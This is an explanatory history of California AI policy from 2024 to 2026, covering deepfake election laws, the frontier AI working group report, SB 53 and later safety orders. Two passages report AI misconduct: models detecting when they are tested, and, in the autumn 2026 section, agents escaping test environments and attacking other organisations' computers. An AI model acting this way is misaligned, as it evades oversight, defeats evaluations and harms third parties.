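Lawmakers had already drafted the main bills against deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, and some had advanced the week before the summit. Newsom began publicly championing the bills that summer, after Elon Musk shared a video with an altered version of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. Newsom promised to make such manipulation illegal, and in September he signed several deepfake bills on stage at Dreamforce. The Harris video probably influenced him more than the exchange with Chayes did.

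Three of the new laws concerned elections, as the California Governor's Office summarised them:

- **AB 2655** required online platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content around the time of a vote, once someone had reported it.
- **AB 2839** extended an existing ban on knowingly distributing deceptive election material from 60 days before an election to 120, and widened it in other ways.
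- **AB 2355** required political committees to say so when they used AI to create or substantially alter an advertisement.

Two of the three laws soon failed in court. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris video and called it parody, sued over AB 2655 and AB 2839 on the day Newsom signed them. On 2 October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law had been in force for about two weeks, and the presidential election was a month away.

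In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and that AB 2839 was unconstitutional. Kohls had not challenged AB 2355, the disclosure rule for political committees.

Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for regulating models regardless of how they were used. The election laws regulated a specific use, much as he preferred, but that use was political speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than almost anything else a state might regulate.

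## What the state and the universities did together afterwards

In the 2023 order, Newsom told GO-Biz to pursue a formal partnership with Berkeley CDSS and Stanford HAI. The heads of both institutes spoke as if one existed in a release from the California Governor's Office on 29 September 2024. Chayes said she was honoured to "continue the partnership", and Li looked forward to a "continued partnership" under the order. Neither they nor the governor's office mentioned a signed agreement, a budget or a starting date.

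Newsom's office publicised an agreement with Nvidia on AI training. Newsom and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, signed it in August 2024, according to the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). The state may also have a memorandum with the universities that it never announced. In public, though, the partnership consisted of people working together, first on the summit and then on a report about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

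### The frontier policy working group

Newsom asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar for that report on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, and had not been listed as a speaker at the summit. Newsom wanted an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, and had said the vetoed bill lacked one.

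The group is connected to the summit mainly through people who took part in both. Li and Chayes had shared a stage with Newsom at the summit four months earlier, as Courthouse News reported. Daniel Ho of Stanford and DJ Patil also spoke there. Ho became a senior adviser on the report, and Patil reviewed the draft, as did a Jason Elliott, presumably the man who spoke at the summit as Newsom's deputy chief of staff. Li and Chayes described the work as a continuation of the partnership, but their statements did not mention the summit. The governor's office mentioned it further down in the same release, as a separate achievement.

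The three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models planned a draft report in early 2025, a public comment period and a final report by summer, according to their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). A week after that update, people involved in the project said they might propose something less intrusive than SB 1047, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom’s California AI Safety Experts Eye Less Intrusive Policy* (2024).

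The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, of whom 14 are from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. They wrote in their own capacity, so neither university formally endorsed the result. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft, and more than 60 people and organisations sent comments. Commenters answered five questions on an online form, according to one public comment, the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

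"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" does not cover AI's effects on jobs, the main subject of the summit. It interprets Newsom's request as concerning the governance of frontier models and suggests that others address the future of work.

### What the group recommended

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the state should use what AI companies know about their own systems but have others check it. It did not argue for or against any bill.

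Newsom had asked for evidence, and "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" defined it broadly. It counted history, computer modelling and deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened. It gave the example of nuclear weapons, which people can predict would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. On this view, lawmakers could meet Newsom's demand without waiting for a disaster. The report also favoured acting early, because the first design choices in a technology are hard to reverse, as engineers found with the internet.

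They also wanted lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

Their more detailed advice began with disclosure. Companies know the most about their models but publish little of what they know. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 34 percent for information about training data, 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. The authors compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies hid damaging research from the public while governments were deciding what to do. They wanted AI developers to disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. They also wanted more information about where people use the models.

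Disclosure can reveal only what a company knows, so the authors also recommended assessments by outsiders. Thousands of independent researchers can find problems that a small internal team would miss, and they have no commercial reason to play down what they find. But many companies' terms of service prohibit this testing, so the authors proposed a legal "safe harbor" for researchers who test models in the public interest, like the protection some cybersecurity testers have.

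Existing whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct. An employee might see a company release a dangerous model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of this kind, and raised the question of whether to cover contractors as well.

The fourth tool was a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. It would require reports from developers and accept them from users. The authors advised defining incidents narrowly at first, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones. They also recommended regular reviews to widen the definition as needed. They hoped agencies could deal with many of the problems under laws they already enforced.

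Finally, any law needs a rule for whom it covers. "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" considered four kinds of threshold: the size of the company, the cost of the model, its measured abilities and its effect on the public. It advised against relying on company size, since a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. It also advised against using computing power alone, because computing power is easy to measure in advance but predicts risk poorly, and any fixed limit soon goes out of date. At most, the report suggested using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

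At the summit, Li had criticised sorting models by computing power, and the report she co-led came close to her view on this point. But everyone who commented on compute thresholds in the draft acknowledged serious flaws in them, so the similarity is weak evidence that anything said at the summit shaped the report.

### Criticism, and the changes between draft and final

KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists the draft's four main requests to lawmakers: require disclosure, have models independently evaluated, protect whistleblowers, and look into a system for reporting harmful models to the government. All four remained in the final report.

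The biggest change in the final report was to its discussion of risks, which said that the evidence for some of them had grown in the three months since the draft. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May. Some models could also detect when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

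The authors made several other revisions:

- They said more about models that companies use internally before any release.
- They acknowledged that forcing companies to publish information could conflict with the First Amendment.
- They strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power.
- They discussed whistleblowers who are not employees.
- They expanded their account of how state and federal rules interact.

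Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws when Newsom released the final report, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. The authors kept the comparison but said they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives. They added that only time would show whether AI companies kept their public commitments.

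Groups that favoured strict rules were divided over the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025). Some welcomed the proposal for outside audits, while others asked for tougher compliance rules. Tech Policy Press' *California governor's report sidesteps AI liability* criticised the panel for avoiding the question of who should pay when AI causes harm. The criticism is fair, and the panel itself conceded that transparency does not guarantee anyone redress. It replied that journalists, researchers and governments can use published information to hold companies to account, which is true but of limited comfort to someone a model has already harmed.

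The group's membership was narrow. All 23 authors came from three institutions, and people from AI companies and advocacy groups could take part only as reviewers or commenters. One of the leaders had also criticised compute-based regulation in front of the governor before he chose her. The reviewers did include Yoshua Bengio, though, a prominent supporter of the vetoed bill. The published summary of the comments contains no complaints about who was in the group.

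### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was already before the Legislature when the draft came out, and he told Bloomberg Law that he wanted to shape it around the group's findings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations and quotes the report beside many of the bill's provisions. The report's link to the law is the best documented in this history, but it does not involve the summit.

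The table compares the report with the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, just before the Legislature passed it.

| Subject | Advice in the report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks and what the company does about them | The largest developers publish a safety framework, review it yearly and summarise their risk assessments for each new model |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | The largest developers disclose their use of outside assessors; no required audits and no protection for researchers |
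| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangerous conduct that is legal, and people who are not employees | Covers reports of catastrophic danger, but only by employees who work on safety risks |
| Incidents | Required reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
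| Internal use of models | Oversight before release | The largest developers send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Coverage | Do not rely on computing power alone; make thresholds easy to change | 10^26 training operations, plus over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties; only the Legislature can change them |
| Training data and public use | Disclose how companies get data and where people use models | Not covered |

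The bill also reflects the idea of marginal risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Industry opposition led to several of the gaps. Earlier versions had required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors who reported dangers and allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covered. Wiener dropped all three provisions. He also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the largest developers from $100 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

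The revenue threshold does not fit well with the group's advice about company size. Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue trains one of the most powerful models in the world. If it used more than 10^26 operations, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework. If it built an equally powerful model with half that computing power, the law would not cover it at all. The group had accepted that lawmakers might exempt small firms to encourage startups, so the choice was defensible, but it leaves a gap that the group had warned about.

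The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

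### CalCompute

SB 53 also revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, and would place it within the University of California if possible. The group did not recommend the cluster, and it considered comments about researchers' lack of computing power outside its scope. Li and Chayes's request at the summit can't have been the source of the plan either, since SB 1047 already included it by then.

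The law creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design the cluster, but does not itself build it. The consortium must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and then dissolves. Four seats are for universities and national laboratories, four for technology experts, three for labour organisations and three for ethicists and other public advocates.

Even this first step depends on funding, because the section on CalCompute takes effect only once the Legislature provides money for it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still nominating candidates and asking for the funding needed to form the consortium. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no filing as of August. Unless lawmakers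 have funded the project since then, there is no consortium to meet the January deadline.

### The Nvidia agreement

The agreement that Newsom and Huang signed in August 2024 was closer to the summit's stated subject. It was meant to train students, educators and workers, create jobs and apply AI to public problems. Nvidia was to bring courses, certifications, hardware, software and AI laboratories to the state's community colleges.

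Both sides had been at the Commonwealth Club less than three months earlier. Hey SoCal's *Gov. Newsom hosts AI summit in San Francisco* names Louis Stewart, Nvidia's head of strategic initiatives, and Sonya Christian of the community colleges among the speakers. They might have discussed the idea there, but the state has not said so. The governor's office repeatedly listed the summit and the agreement near each other among Newsom's achievements without saying that one led to the other. The two are linked only through the people and organisations involved, and the announcements mention no role for Berkeley or Stanford in the agreement.

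### The safety orders of autumn 2026

By September 2026, even Newsom thought SB 53 was too narrow. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments, reached the internet and attacked other organisations' computers. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on 18 September he ordered GovOps and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend stronger rules by 16 November. He asked for ways to require outside evaluations, independent checks of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The bill he vetoed two years earlier had also included a kill switch.

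Newsom also wanted companies to report more kinds of incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that escaped and hacked a company without hurting anyone might qualify under a separate category for deceiving its developer, but only if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition and widening it with experience, and Newsom's proposal more or less followed that advice.

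On 23 September he named four experts to advise on the recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI alignment and regulation
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting head of the White House science office
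- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute

No one came from Berkeley, and Newsom did not reappoint Li, Chayes or Cuéllar. He introduced Reich as a Stanford professor without mentioning a role at Stanford HAI. Hadfield had reviewed the working group's draft in 2025, the only direct personal connection between the two groups. None of the four had been on the summit's list of speakers.

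GovOps, which had co-hosted the summit, wrote the resulting report. The agency was now led by Nick Maduros, who had run the tax department when it tried out GenAI in 2024. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Its recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

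These proposals go much further than the 2025 report, which relied mainly on companies to disclose what they were doing and on others to check it. They also bring back the independent audits that Wiener had given up to get SB 53 passed. In his announcement, the governor attributed the proposals to the recent incidents and the lack of federal oversight, not to the summit.

Most of the recommendations need new laws. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, and that he planned an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed (*Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, reprinted from CalMatters). The new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably decide whether to call a special session. He has called the GovOps report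 "a starting point that I will build on".
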